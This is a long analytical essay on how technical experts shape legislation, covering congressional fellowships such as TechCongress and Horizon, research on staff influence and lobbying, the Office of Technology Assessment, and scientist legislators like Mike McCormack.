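It is less clear whether all 35 still work in Congress. TechCongress describes them as "serving as staffers", but it reached that number by adding five new hires to 30 earlier ones, without subtracting anyone who left. In 2023 Moore said just under 30 technologists were already on staff because of TechCongress, with a goal of about 60 by 2026. Either hiring slowed sharply or the two counts measure different things. A list of names with start and end dates would settle this.

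How long fellows stay matters a great deal if Moore is right about how quickly they improve. He estimates that someone who produces one unit of work in the fellowship year produces three in the second year, nine in the third and 27 in the fourth. If 27 of every 100 fellows stayed for four years and the rest left after one, the 27 would do 94% of the work. Moore's multipliers are a guess, and congressional staff often leave before four years. But even if output never rose, the 27 would still do 60% of the work. Retention is therefore a better measure of a programme than the number of people it places.

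Among the five fellows hired to stay on in 2025, Ilona Bodnar joined the Senate's homeland security committee and Rahul Hebbar the House Foreign Affairs Committee, both as technology specialists. Technical experts in personal offices often become generalists. Dhruv Kathuria, another of the five, covers emerging technologies, labour, trade, manufacturing and consumer protection for Representative Jan Schakowsky.

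Shorr found high satisfaction among fellows and supervisors. One supervisor compared the fellows favourably with AAAS fellows, who seemed to find it harder to move beyond their research specialities. Shorr's interviews describe the job well, but they are weak evidence of the programme's effect. He states that his project "did not focus on judging performance or probing for weakness", and he put suggested corrections to the programme in a separate confidential report. The Ford Foundation, which also funded TechCongress, funded the evaluation, according to FedScoop's *Tech fellows provide value for members of Congress*.

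Moore's larger claims are even weaker. He attributes Congress's interest in regulating AI to the technologists on its staff, and notes that the Senate Judiciary Committee held eleven hearings on technology in less than a year of the 2023–2025 Congress, compared with four in the two years before Mark Zuckerberg testified in 2018. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a simpler explanation, since it would probably have led even a committee with no technologists to hold hearings on AI in 2023.

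TechCongress's results also cover a wider group than technical experts. Khan writes that the programme has broadened its idea of a technologist and accepted journalists, economists and public health researchers as well as engineers.

### California's state fellowship

The California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), a nonprofit that advises the state government, has placed scientists with the legislature since 2009. Some legislators did not want them. Scientists had a reputation in Sacramento for being arrogant and narrow-minded, and CCST's early selection process may not have helped, because its interviews resembled oral exams on the candidate's research.

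CCST changed its selection process over the first five years. It now scores candidates on leadership potential, communication and collaboration, commitment to the programme's mission, ability to benefit from the year, and scientific ability, in that order. Everyone who reaches an interview is already a good scientist, which helps explain why scientific ability ranks last. The ranking still suggests that, above some threshold, more expertise adds little to a fellow's value.

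The programme has had 172 fellows in 15 years. As of 2024, about 36% of its alumni worked in California state government and another 48% in related jobs in Sacramento, so 84% were in policy-related careers. The 36% includes staff at executive agencies, where CCST began placing groups of fellows in 2019, so it overstates how many stayed with the legislature. Some alumni have reached senior positions in the legislature. Laura Shybut, a 2017 fellow, for example, became chief consultant to the Assembly's utilities and energy committee and has hosted fellows herself.

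CCST also surveyed 67 former fellows after the programme's first decade. 89% reported that their office had changed course after they corrected a technical misunderstanding, and 56% said this happened weekly or monthly. Asking fellows makes sense because prevented mistakes leave little trace in the law, but the fellows were judging their own importance. They may also have counted a corrected sentence in a briefing the same as an abandoned bill.

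Legislators valued the programme enough to pay for it, which is stronger evidence than favourable survey responses. California contributed $31.5 million between 2019 and 2023, most of it towards a $30 million endowment that supports up to ten fellows a year. At a typical spending rate of 4%, the endowment provides about $120,000 a year per fellow. However, the state had a budget surplus to spend on one-off projects at the time, and CCST had struggled to get public funding before then.

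### Horizon

The Horizon Institute for Public Service began placing fellows in 2022 and had placed more than 80 by early 2026, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. Most of the fellows work on AI or biotechnology, so this is the most relevant programme for someone with AI safety expertise.

A minority of fellows go to Congress, and the rest work in executive agencies and think tanks. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Those 15 are about 19% of the 80 fellows, but the two counts have different dates, and the count of 15 may leave out some committee placements.

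Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time roles in policy or government. It doesn't give a separate rate for Congress, and the overall figure is consistent with almost any rate there because it includes congressional fellows who join think tanks as well as those hired by their host committees. Some hosts, including the Senate Commerce Committee, do hire their fellows. Founders Pledge, a charity evaluator, makes a case for Horizon in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, but its evidence is also mainly about the jobs fellows got.

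Horizon fellows do not have to be technical experts either. Horizon accepts historians and lawyers. Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes* profiles Charlie Mlcek, who became an AI policy fellow with the House Energy and Commerce Committee straight after an undergraduate degree in economics. For 2027, Horizon will place its most junior fellows only at think tanks.

### The dispute over Horizon's funders

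In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through Horizon. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many people in the movement worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Three senators who led the Senate's work on AI (Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young) had Horizon fellows, and so did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

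Some critics objected to what they expected the fellows to promote. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on existential danger would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought that requiring licences for advanced AI would protect the leading companies from competition. Critics saw a financial interest as well as an ideological one, because Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

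Others objected to the arrangement itself. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was behind the fellows' funding. He asked how people would react if a pro-Israel lobby group funded foreign policy experts in Congress through a separate foundation.

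Zwetsloot replied that Horizon had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. He later told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who want specific policy outcomes. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied any financial motive and said that rules for the most advanced models would burden large companies more than small ones. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. Heinrich's office said senior staff always supervised his fellow, and Young's office described its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, as having only limited involvement in AI policy.

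The hosts do have control, but that doesn't fully answer the critics. An office can choose freely, but only from the available candidates, so the selection of those candidates can shape advice without anyone giving instructions. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

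The critics produced more evidence of fellows' access than of their influence. Politico established that fellows worked in important offices and attended a closed Senate forum on AI, but it did not identify a clause that a fellow had changed.

Outside money is also neither banned outright nor always allowed. Politico and Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, both cite the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that lets nonprofits pay such fellows. The House's ethics rule concerns work that benefits the sponsor, and it does not clearly cover a nonprofit whose donors merely care how a bill turns out. Stretton's stricter rule would cover Horizon, but it would also affect many AAAS fellows, because physics and nuclear societies have views on research budgets and reactor rules.

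Horizon's funding has broadened since 2022, though public records cannot show by how much. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* counts $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave 39%. Another 46% came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money from donors whom the tax filings don't identify.

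The Washington Examiner later raised concerns that fellows had supported limits on exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that the chipmaker Nvidia opposes. That criticism is hard to reconcile with the earlier charge that the fellows were serving the AI industry. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows held a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism, and some had published essays arguing against heavy regulation.

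Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that by September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Whatever the merits of the criticism, this is a practical problem for fellows because, as in the signalling model, a suspicious office will discount a fellow's advice, and it cannot easily tell whether a particular fellow shares the funder's views. Their association with effective altruism had not kept Horizon fellows out of Republican offices earlier, since those offices had hosted more of them than Democratic offices had.

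### Would they have gone into policy anyway?

The programmes' figures on later careers cannot be ranked, because they count different destinations.

| Programme | Destination | Share of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| AAAS, congressional fellows only | Any policy work | About a third |
| TechCongress | Full-time staff job in Congress | 27% |
| CCST | California state government | 36% |
| CCST | Any policy-related career | 84% |
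| Horizon | Full-time role in policy or government | Over 90% |

The figures also reflect a selection effect, since some fellows would have gone into policy without the fellowship. The natural comparison group is applicants who reached the final round but did not get a place.

The Harvard People Lab paper *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?* compares fellows with finalists, drawing on more than 2,000 applicants to four US programmes. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job. They remained significantly more likely to work in government up to eight years after starting.

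This is much better evidence than a retention rate. It probably still overstates the effect somewhat, since selectors try to pick the strongest finalists, but the finalists they turned down would have to be much worse at finding government jobs to explain a 30-point gap. The result does not show whether the fellows were better at those jobs than the people who would otherwise have held them. It also covers government jobs in general, and a legislature has far fewer openings than agencies.

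If the same gap applied to Horizon, about 60 of every 100 fellows would have gone into policy or government anyway, and the fellowship would account for about 30 more. This is only an illustration, because Horizon's category includes think tanks, unlike the People Lab's.

A similar study of jobs in Congress would cost little. TechCongress could list everyone who reached its final round and look them up in Congress's public payroll records one, three and five years later. If 27% of fellows and 10% of rejected finalists had become congressional staff, a study with about 80 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. TechCongress has already had more fellows than that. The comparison would be more convincing if TechCongress chose fellows by lottery from finalists of equal merit.

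Influence on bills is harder to study because few offices host fellows and few bills pass. But a programme could at least avoid relying on memory by having fellows record each month which changes they had proposed. Independent readers could later compare every proposal with the final text, so that failed proposals were counted too. Some host offices would be reluctant to let anyone see the records.

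### Three provisions linked to fellows

The energy foundation, with its seven successive fellows, is unusually well documented. Other cases give the fellows less to stand on.

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to cut fees for companies developing advanced reactors and to make licensing more efficient. The American Nuclear Society's *2025 Congressional Fellows reflect on their terms* cites two of the society's fellows, Bradley Williams and Emily Caffrey, who worked on the act, as examples of how varied the job is. Williams was a fellow in 2020, three years before senators introduced the act, so he must have worked either on an earlier proposal or on the act in a later policy job. By the time Caffrey was a fellow in 2024, the Senate had already approved a version as part of a defence bill, though it was later removed from that bill. She could have influenced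 the final wording, but the Senate passed the act by 88 votes to 2, and it would almost certainly have become law without either fellow.

A Horizon fellow's connection to the GAIN AI Act is more doubtful. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the bill in 2025 to give American buyers priority over foreign buyers for the most advanced chips. Banks's office had hosted a Horizon fellow, and during that time it worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office on letters about Nvidia and China. Banks's office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Many national security conservatives supported such controls without prompting from effective altruists. The Senate added the measure to its annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final law that December.

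TechCongress has a better claim to have inspired a provision that created more fellowships. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020 set up the Technology and National Security Fellowship, which places recent science and engineering graduates with the Defense Department and Congress. In TechCongress' *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021), Moore said that Senators Tom Cotton and Jeanne Shaheen wrote the provision and that it was modelled on his programme. The two programmes closely resemble each other, and TechCongress had been placing people in Senate offices for several years. But AAAS had by then been running congressional fellowships for 46 years and could also have been the model, so confirmation from either senator would make the claim much stronger.

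## What permanent staff and in-house technical offices have influenced

Fellows who stay in Congress join a workforce that turns over quickly and includes few people with technical training. Staff account for perhaps 40% of the gap in legislative work between busy and quiet House offices, but nobody seems to have estimated what technically trained staff contribute. Congress has also employed experts in neutral research offices. These offices have had some traceable effects on law, though their experts cannot campaign for what they conclude.

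### Pay, turnover and technical training

No official body seems to publish a regular count of congressional staff with technical degrees. The best-known figure comes from Travis Moore of TechCongress, who said he had found only seven people with formal technical training among about 3,500 legislative staff, or 0.2%. That was probably too low even at the time, since Moore could count only the people he found and had a programme to promote. The 35 fellows who have since become staff through TechCongress would make up 1% of the same workforce if all of them had stayed. Looser definitions give much higher figures. For example, 16% of offices in the trial by Crowley and colleagues had someone with a doctorate in any subject.

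Pay is a likely reason for the shortage. *Puppetmasters or Pawns?* (Kao and Ji, 2025) used House payroll records from 2016 to 2022 to follow about 15,000 people who worked for individual members and earned just under $45,000 a year on average. That average includes receptionists and caseworkers, and only about a quarter of the staff were in legislative jobs at any one time. The House has had a minimum salary of $45,000 since September 2022, so the average must have risen. Even so, the median computing job in the United States paid about $106,000 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

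The average staffer stayed in Congress for just over two years and held each job title for 1.3 years. Each House member can employ at most 18 full-time staff, so staff often have to change offices to get promoted. If Moore is right that former fellows do their best work in their fourth year, most staff leave long before then.

A typical House office relies on one or two veterans. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, 2018) found that House members employed an average of 5.7 legislative staff, with about 12 years of experience in Congress between them. In 2013 and 2014, the longest-serving legislative staffer in an average office had seven years' experience.

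### How much of an office's output comes from its staff

Staff do not sign the bills they write, so their contribution is hard to separate from the member's. Kao and Ji's solution was to follow about 2,800 people who moved between offices. If one office becomes busier when a staffer arrives, and the office that the staffer left becomes quieter, the staffer was probably productive. Their basic model is:

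output of an office in a quarter = sum of its staff's contributions + the office's own contribution + an effect for that quarter + chance

The office's own contribution includes the member's ability and anything else that stays constant, such as a safe seat. In an invented example, a busy office works on 30 bills a quarter and a quiet one on 10. If the staff contribute 14 bills in the busy office and 6 in the quiet one, they account for 8 of the 20-bill gap, or 40%.

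In the real data, staff accounted for 49% of the gap in bills between offices above and below the median in the simplest version of the model, and at least 40% across all methods. They accounted for only 20% to 25% of the gap in bills that got out of committee or passed the House, where committee staff and party leaders have more control. The share was again about 40% for bills that became law. Kao and Ji suggest that personal staff help with negotiations between the chambers, but this is a guess.

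These figures need some care because the study counted every bill a member cosponsored from the day of its introduction. Other offices mostly wrote some of those bills, and a staffer who is good at finding bills to join would look productive. The staff share also includes the effect of anything that moves with a person, such as a lobbyist who keeps supplying them with draft text. But the model attributes the work of staff who never move to the office, which probably makes the staff share too low. Output did not start to change before the staffer arrived, which is some evidence that people were not simply moving to offices that were already getting busier.

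An individual's share is much smaller than 40%. The average office in the data had about 13 staff, so splitting the 40% evenly would give each person about 3% of the gap, or about 7% if it were split among six legislative staff. These are crude averages, and a very good legislative director could matter far more.

The study also gives some evidence of where a new expert would be most useful. Staff contributed more when they worked for effective members, so a scientist who wants to change laws has reason to consider a member's record as well as the member's interest in science. Teams with varied education and work experience were slightly more productive, which may be a reason to hire a scientist into an office full of political science graduates. Staff became less productive after promotion to chief of staff, presumably because they spent more time managing.

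Staff accounted for little of the ideological gap between the parties, but for about 80% of the differences between offices on a second, less partisan dimension of voting and bill content. Staff might have similar influence on a technical subject that has not yet divided the parties, although that dimension does not measure technical subjects specifically.

### Experience in Congress

Crosson and colleagues tested whether members pass more legislation when their staff have spent longer in Congress. They compared each House member's Legislative Effectiveness Score across years, using data from 1997 to 2013. The table shows how the score changed with five more years of staff experience.

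| Whose experience rises by five years | Group of members | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| All legislative staff combined | All members | No clear change |
| All legislative staff combined | Committee chairs | +14% |
| All legislative staff combined | First-term members | +11% |
| The most experienced legislative staffer | All members | +17% |
| The most experienced legislative staffer | Committee chairs | +36% |
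| The most experienced legislative staffer | Members who are not chairs | +14% |

The 17% estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 29%. Neither spending more on legislative staff nor employing more of them had a detectable effect. Experienced staff seem to help chairs because chairs have the power to use the help, and new members because they do not yet know how the House works.

Crosson and colleagues overstate their case when they say that their method "fully counters" the objection that members who care about lawmaking hire more experienced people. Comparing each member with themselves over time removes differences between members that stay constant, but a member who becomes more ambitious in a fourth term might hire a veteran and introduce better bills for the same reason. The first-term result can't rely on this comparison at all, because each member has only one first term. The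 estimates for chairs also rest on only 161 observations.

If the 17% is roughly right, it is about as large as the advantages associated with military service or an elite degree. But experience here means years in Congress, so a physicist who has just started there has none. Five additional years is more than twice the length of the average House staff career. The results better support keeping one technical expert on staff for a decade than hiring several for a year each.

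Much less research covers committee staff, who handle most negotiations over bill text. A 2023 study by Ommundsen, cited by Kao and Ji, found that committees with experienced staff produced more legislation.

Montgomery and Nyhan (2017), in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, looked for staff influence by linking members who had recently employed the same senior aide and testing whether linked members were unusually similar. When a member's linked colleagues scored one point higher on legislative effectiveness, the member scored 0.043 points higher (95% credible interval 0.01 to 0.10). This is a very small effect, since the average score is 1. The effect was no longer clearly above zero after they added links through more junior policy staff.

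For voting, the pattern reversed. Senior staff alone made no detectable difference, but members linked by senior or policy staff voted slightly more alike, with a coefficient of 0.028. Members may also hire from colleagues who resemble them, so Montgomery and Nyhan tested links between members who would only later share a senior aide. For effectiveness, these future links had a coefficient of 0.027, over half the main result of 0.043, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from either that result or zero. Montgomery and Nyhan therefore caution against treating their results as entirely causal. In the lower houses of Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico, legislators who shared staff did not consistently vote more alike.

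Their data also show that fewer than 50 of the 12,938 people who held senior or policy jobs in members' offices worked for members of both parties. A technical expert who takes a first job with a Democrat will probably never work for a Republican, which is a serious disadvantage for someone whose subject needs bipartisan support.

Until 1995, some groups of House members pooled money from their office budgets to pay for shared staff and research. The new Republican majority then barred these groups from using House resources directly. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* reports that the groups' leaders became less effective lawmakers relative to their colleagues. This is close to a natural experiment, and better evidence than comparing well-staffed and poorly staffed members, because the leaders did not choose to lose their staff. But they lost a network and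 a platform at the same time, so the loss of staff may not explain the whole decline.

### What senior staff believe about voters

Staff influence is more useful when staff understand the subject, but senior staff often misjudge public opinion. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors in August 2016. They asked what percentage of constituents would support each of five policies, then compared the answers with estimates from large opinion polls.

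About 91% of the staff underestimated their constituents' support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Every Democratic staffer underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, while nearly every Republican overestimated it. Staff whose own opinions differed more from their constituents' made larger errors, as did those who had more contact with business and conservative groups.

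The survey had only 101 respondents from 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6%, and Democratic offices were somewhat overrepresented. The errors on guns and carbon are too large and consistent for the sample alone to explain. The survey measured beliefs but did not test whether those beliefs changed any member's vote.

Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also estimated that about 45% of the staff surveyed had at some point changed their minds about legislation after a group donated to their member, but this result is much less certain. Few people would admit this directly, so the survey used a list experiment. Everyone saw a list of statements and reported only how many were true of them, and a random half saw an additional statement about donations. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share for whom that statement was true. With roughly 50 people in each group,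 and assuming a standard deviation of one statement, the margin of error would be about 40 percentage points either way.

Technical experts can probably make these mistakes too. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found that staff tend to project their own views onto constituents, and someone who has spent years worrying about a technical risk could easily assume that voters worry about it too. An expert who improves an office's understanding of the science can therefore also mislead it about public opinion.

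### What lobbying firms pay for

Many staff leave to become lobbyists, and their later earnings give some indication of what clients pay them for. If clients mainly want policy knowledge, a former aide's earnings should mostly hold up after their old boss leaves Congress, because the aide still knows as much as before.

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen found in *Revolving door lobbyists* (2012) that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The fall was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator was more senior or held more powerful committee seats. According to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), revenue also fell after a small group of unexpected departures, which makes it less likely that lobbyists were already reducing their work before the senator left.

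The 24% is good evidence that one connection has considerable value, but knowledge doesn't necessarily account for the other 76%, because former aides usually know many other members and staff, who don't leave at the same time. The lost revenue may also partly reflect knowledge, since knowing how a particular senator thinks is worth little once the senator has gone.

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, examined the whole federal lobbying industry, about 37,000 people between 1999 and 2008. They used campaign donations as evidence of connections and classed lobbyists as experts if they worked on a narrow range of issues. When politicians moved to new committees, the lobbyists connected to them tended to change subject. A lobbyist who had worked on health care, for example, would start to cover defence if the politician moved to a defence committee.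 That is hard to explain if clients were paying only for health care knowledge.

Expertise still had some value. Experts were more likely than other lobbyists to have connections in the opposing party, which fits the informational theory, since a politician can learn more from advisers with different biases. Both experts and well-connected lobbyists earned more than others, but the premium was more consistent for connections. Lobbyists tied to a party earned more when it was in power. When a subject became prominent, generalists moved into it and its specialists did not earn more.

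Bertrand and colleagues measured expertise by how much a lobbyist specialized, so a lawyer who worked only on drug pricing would count as an expert, but a chemist who worked on several subjects would not. Their closest evidence on technical training is that large lobbying firms employed few technically trained people, even for work on biotechnology and nuclear energy.

Connections and knowledge are also harder to separate than the two studies imply. Awad and Minaudier (2025), in *Persuasive lobbying and the value of connections*, point out that interest groups usually want access in order to share information and influence policy. A client might pay for a meeting because it has a good technical argument but no one to present it to. So for a scientist on a congressional staff, relationships probably determine whether anyone uses their knowledge, and the lobbying market gives staff little reason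 to acquire more.

A paper by Fong, Lowande and Rauh, listed by the Center for Effective Lawmaking, supports the last point. They combined staff employment records with attendance at training sessions on overseeing the executive branch. Staff were more likely to learn these skills when their jobs were secure and when the skills would help them outside Congress, especially after their party won the presidency. The skills were usually worth too little outside Congress to attract many staff without a subsidy. Fellowships and publicly funded technical offices are two forms of subsidy.

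### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, partly because members had struggled to judge the executive branch's claims about projects such as supersonic airliners. The office started work in 1974 and produced about 750 reports and papers before it closed in 1995. By then it had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of around $22 million, roughly 1% of legislative branch spending.

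A board of six senators and six House members, split equally between the parties, governed the Office of Technology Assessment. Committee chairs usually requested the studies, often with the support of the senior minority member, and the board decided which to approve. Staff then recruited an advisory panel of outside experts and interested parties, such as companies, unions and environmental groups. The panel criticised drafts but did not have to agree with them, and the board authorised publication without endorsing the conclusions. A full assessment often took 18 months to two years. It normally set out options for Congress and their likely consequences instead of recommending one.

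The influence of most of these reports is impossible to trace, but two of them have unusually clear links to a decision.

In 1979 OTA published a study of vaccine policy that used the pneumococcal vaccine, which protects against a common cause of pneumonia, as a test case. OTA estimated that vaccinating people aged 65 and over would cost only about $1,000 per year of healthy life gained. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, did not then cover preventive care, but in December 1980 Congress made the vaccine the first preventive service it covered. The vaccine was new and cheap, so Congress might have covered it eventually anyway. But OTA plausibly brought the decision forward by years, because Congress acted soon after the study, did what the analysis supported, and kept the general exclusion for other preventive care.

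The second case began in 1983, when the Reagan administration planned to make wider use of polygraph tests on federal employees to find the sources of leaks. A House committee asked OTA whether the tests worked. OTA's review, published that November, found some evidence that they could help in investigations of specific incidents but very little to support using them to screen large numbers of people. The White House suspended that part of its plan early the next year. In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which stopped most private employers from screening workers with the tests. Supporters of the bill cited OTA's findings.

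It is less clear that the 1988 polygraph law depended on OTA's work. Unions and civil liberties groups had campaigned against polygraphs for years, and some states already restricted them. OTA gave opponents of the tests a credible scientific argument, but politics determined whom the law protected. It exempted government employers, although the original request was about government employees.

### Why it closed and did not come back

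Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising to shrink government, and closing one of Congress's own agencies was an easy way to show they meant it. OTA's critics also said that its reports arrived too late for many decisions and duplicated work by other agencies and the National Academies. Some Republicans still resented its work on missile defence. In 1984 OTA had published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defence, which concluded that a near-perfect shield against nuclear missiles was too unlikely to base policy on. When the Pentagon objected strongly, OTA had outside experts re-examine the paper and refused to withdraw it.

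OTA did have Republican defenders, including Representative Amo Houghton, a former chief executive of the glassmaker Corning. In 1995 the House voted to keep a smaller version of it, but the Senate would not, and the final spending bill left it out.

Bruce Bimber, who wrote a book on OTA, attributed its closure partly to its neutrality. The office avoided making enemies by not taking sides, so no party or interest group depended on it enough to fight for it. It also worked mainly for committee leaders, and many members first elected in 1992 and 1994 had never used it. Bimber's argument is persuasive, but neutrality cannot be the whole explanation, because other neutral agencies survived the same cuts. Those agencies were larger and did routine work for every member.

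Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it. In 2018 the House voted 217 to 195 against an amendment to give it $2.5 million. The following year, under Democratic control, the House approved $6 million, but the Senate did not agree and the final law included no money for the office.

By then Congress had a cheaper alternative to reviving OTA. The National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had asked to study the question, advised against a revival in its 2019 report. It recommended building up the existing agencies and creating a small office to help committees recruit science advisers, since members also needed people to interpret technical reports for them. Congress did not create that office. Members who wanted more expertise could support the expansion already under way at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and OTA's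 opponents had no reason to change their minds.

### The American and British offices that survived

GAO began doing occasional technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated team in January 2019. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) began in 1989 with private donations after the government declined to pay for it. Parliament took over the funding in 1993 and made the office permanent in 2001.

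| | OTA | GAO's team | POST |
|---|---|---|---|
| In operation | 1974–1995 | Since 2019 | Since 1989 |
| Size | About 140 permanent staff | More than 100 staff | Much smaller, with help from visiting doctoral students |
| Who oversees it | Twelve legislators, split equally by party | The head of GAO | A board of MPs, peers and outside experts |
| Typical work | Long assessments | Long assessments, two-page briefs and audits | Four-page briefings |
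| Form of advice | Options | Options in assessments, recommendations in audits | Summaries of evidence |

GAO's team belongs to a large agency that Congress needs for other reasons, an advantage OTA lacked. It also answers the complaint about speed with short briefs and informal technical help. But its future depends on GAO's. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget by nearly half, while GAO and the Trump administration were in conflict over whether the government had illegally withheld funds. The final law kept the budget roughly level.

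There is less evidence on what the team has changed. GAO tracks whether agencies carry out its recommendations and typically reports that they carry out about three-quarters within four years. That rate comes mostly from audits and does not apply to technology assessments, which usually offer policy options to Congress and others. Nobody is obliged to respond to these options, so GAO has no comparable rate for them.

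For *The Role of Research in the UK Parliament* (2017), Kenny, Rose and colleagues surveyed and interviewed MPs, peers and parliamentary staff. Those who took part wanted short, clear and timely research from a source they considered credible. They used it to question ministers and understand a subject, but also to support positions they already held. POST's briefings suit these needs well. However, some of the researchers worked for POST, and what people say they find useful is evidence of access more than of influence. POST's work mostly informs debates and committee inquiries, so any effect on a bill is usually indirect.

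### What an expert with a cause gives up

An expert in a neutral office can reach both parties, which a personal-office staffer almost never can. The job also tends to last longer than two years and does not end when a member loses an election. As in the signalling model, lawmakers can believe detailed advice from a neutral adviser that they would discount from an advocate.

In exchange, the expert cannot argue for a particular bill and often cannot choose the subject. A GAO analyst who thinks Congress should license a dangerous technology can include licensing among the options, explain its drawbacks fairly, and correct a weak argument against it. If the analyst writes a passage campaigning for licensing, managers and reviewers will probably remove it, and if they don't, the office may lose the trust that made its advice useful.

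OTA's missile defence paper shows that neutral experts can reach unwelcome conclusions. Carter could call the shield unrealistic because that was a technical judgment and the reviewers supported it, but he could not have used the office to organise votes against the programme. The Medicare case was easier because the analysis supported an inexpensive benefit for older people, which members had good reason to vote for.

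The choice therefore depends on what is holding a proposal back. If lawmakers disagree about a fact, such as whether a test works, a neutral office is probably the better place to settle it. If they accept the facts but the proposal lacks a bill, a sponsor or a majority, an expert can do more on the staff of a committee whose chair wants to act.

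## What individual scientists achieved as legislators

Unlike an analyst in a neutral office, an elected scientist can campaign openly for a cause and keep doing so for decades. Mike McCormack, George Brown, Vern Ehlers, Rush Holt and Cédric Villani all campaigned openly, and each had at least one proposal that became law. None can convincingly claim that a major law would have failed without them. Their clearest results depended heavily on committee posts and majorities, and often had little to do with their own research.

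### When a case history supports a claim of influence

Case histories have no control group, so a claim that a member changed a law has to rest on details that would be surprising if the member had made no difference. The claim is stronger if the member acted before others did, since someone who joins a popular cause late may only be following. It is also stronger if the final text matches what the member proposed, and if opponents, or colleagues with no reason to flatter the member, give them the credit. The hardest condition to meet is that nobody else was about to do the same thing.

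Some of these details are much more informative than others. Suppose we start with a 20% chance that a law depended on its sponsor, which is odds of 1 to 4. If a matching text turns up in 90% of cases where the sponsor mattered and 45% of cases where the sponsor did not, finding one doubles the odds to 1 to 2, or a 33% chance. If a tribute from an ally appears in 90% and 75% of those cases, respectively, also finding one raises the chance only to about 38%. If an opponent credited the sponsor instead, and that happens in 30% and 5% of cases, the chance would rise from 33% to 75%.

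These percentages are invented, and multiplying odds this way assumes the pieces of evidence are independent. Tributes often aren't independent, because obituary writers read each other's work.

### Mike McCormack, 1971–1981

McCormack had a master's degree in chemistry and spent two decades as a research scientist at Hanford, the government's plutonium site in Washington state, according to Physics Today's *Six scientists in search of a Congressional seat*. He had also served 14 years in the state legislature before he won a House seat as a Democrat in 1970.

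The science committee put McCormack in charge of an energy task force during his first term, well before the oil embargo of October 1973 made the subject urgent. He presided over the committee's July 1974 hearing on a solar research bill, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *Solar Energy Research, Development, and Demonstration Act of 1974* (1974). He later chaired the subcommittee on energy research and production.

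His best-supported achievement is the electric vehicle act of 1976. The House first passed his bill by 308 votes to 60 in September 1975, according to Voteview's *94th Congress > House > Vote 375*. President Ford vetoed it a year later, calling it a "massive spending program" for work that private industry could do better (*Veto of the Electric and Hybrid Vehicle Research, Development and Demonstration Bill*, 1976). Congress overrode him within four days, by 307 to 101 in the House and 53 to 20 in the Senate. *Congress's Fifty Year Mission to Transition Motor Vehicles* (Dotson, 2025) counts only 32 overrides out of just over 300 vetoes in about five decades.

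The act set up a five-year, $160 million programme and required the government to buy or lease 2,500 electric or hybrid vehicles, then 5,000 more advanced ones. McCormack led the effort in the House. The Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 8800* (1976) lists the bill's sponsors as McCormack and 22 others.

But others were pursuing the same idea. Senator Warren Magnuson, a lawyer, had introduced an electric vehicle bill in 1966 and chaired the Senate Commerce Committee by the time of the override. Charlie Rose, a lawyer and House member from North Carolina, owned an electric car and, according to Dotson, reportedly gave about 50 members rides around Capitol Hill to win their votes. The evidence therefore puts McCormack on the fourth rung of the ladder, a provision enacted, but it does not show that electric vehicle research would have gone without federal money if he had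 stayed at Hanford.

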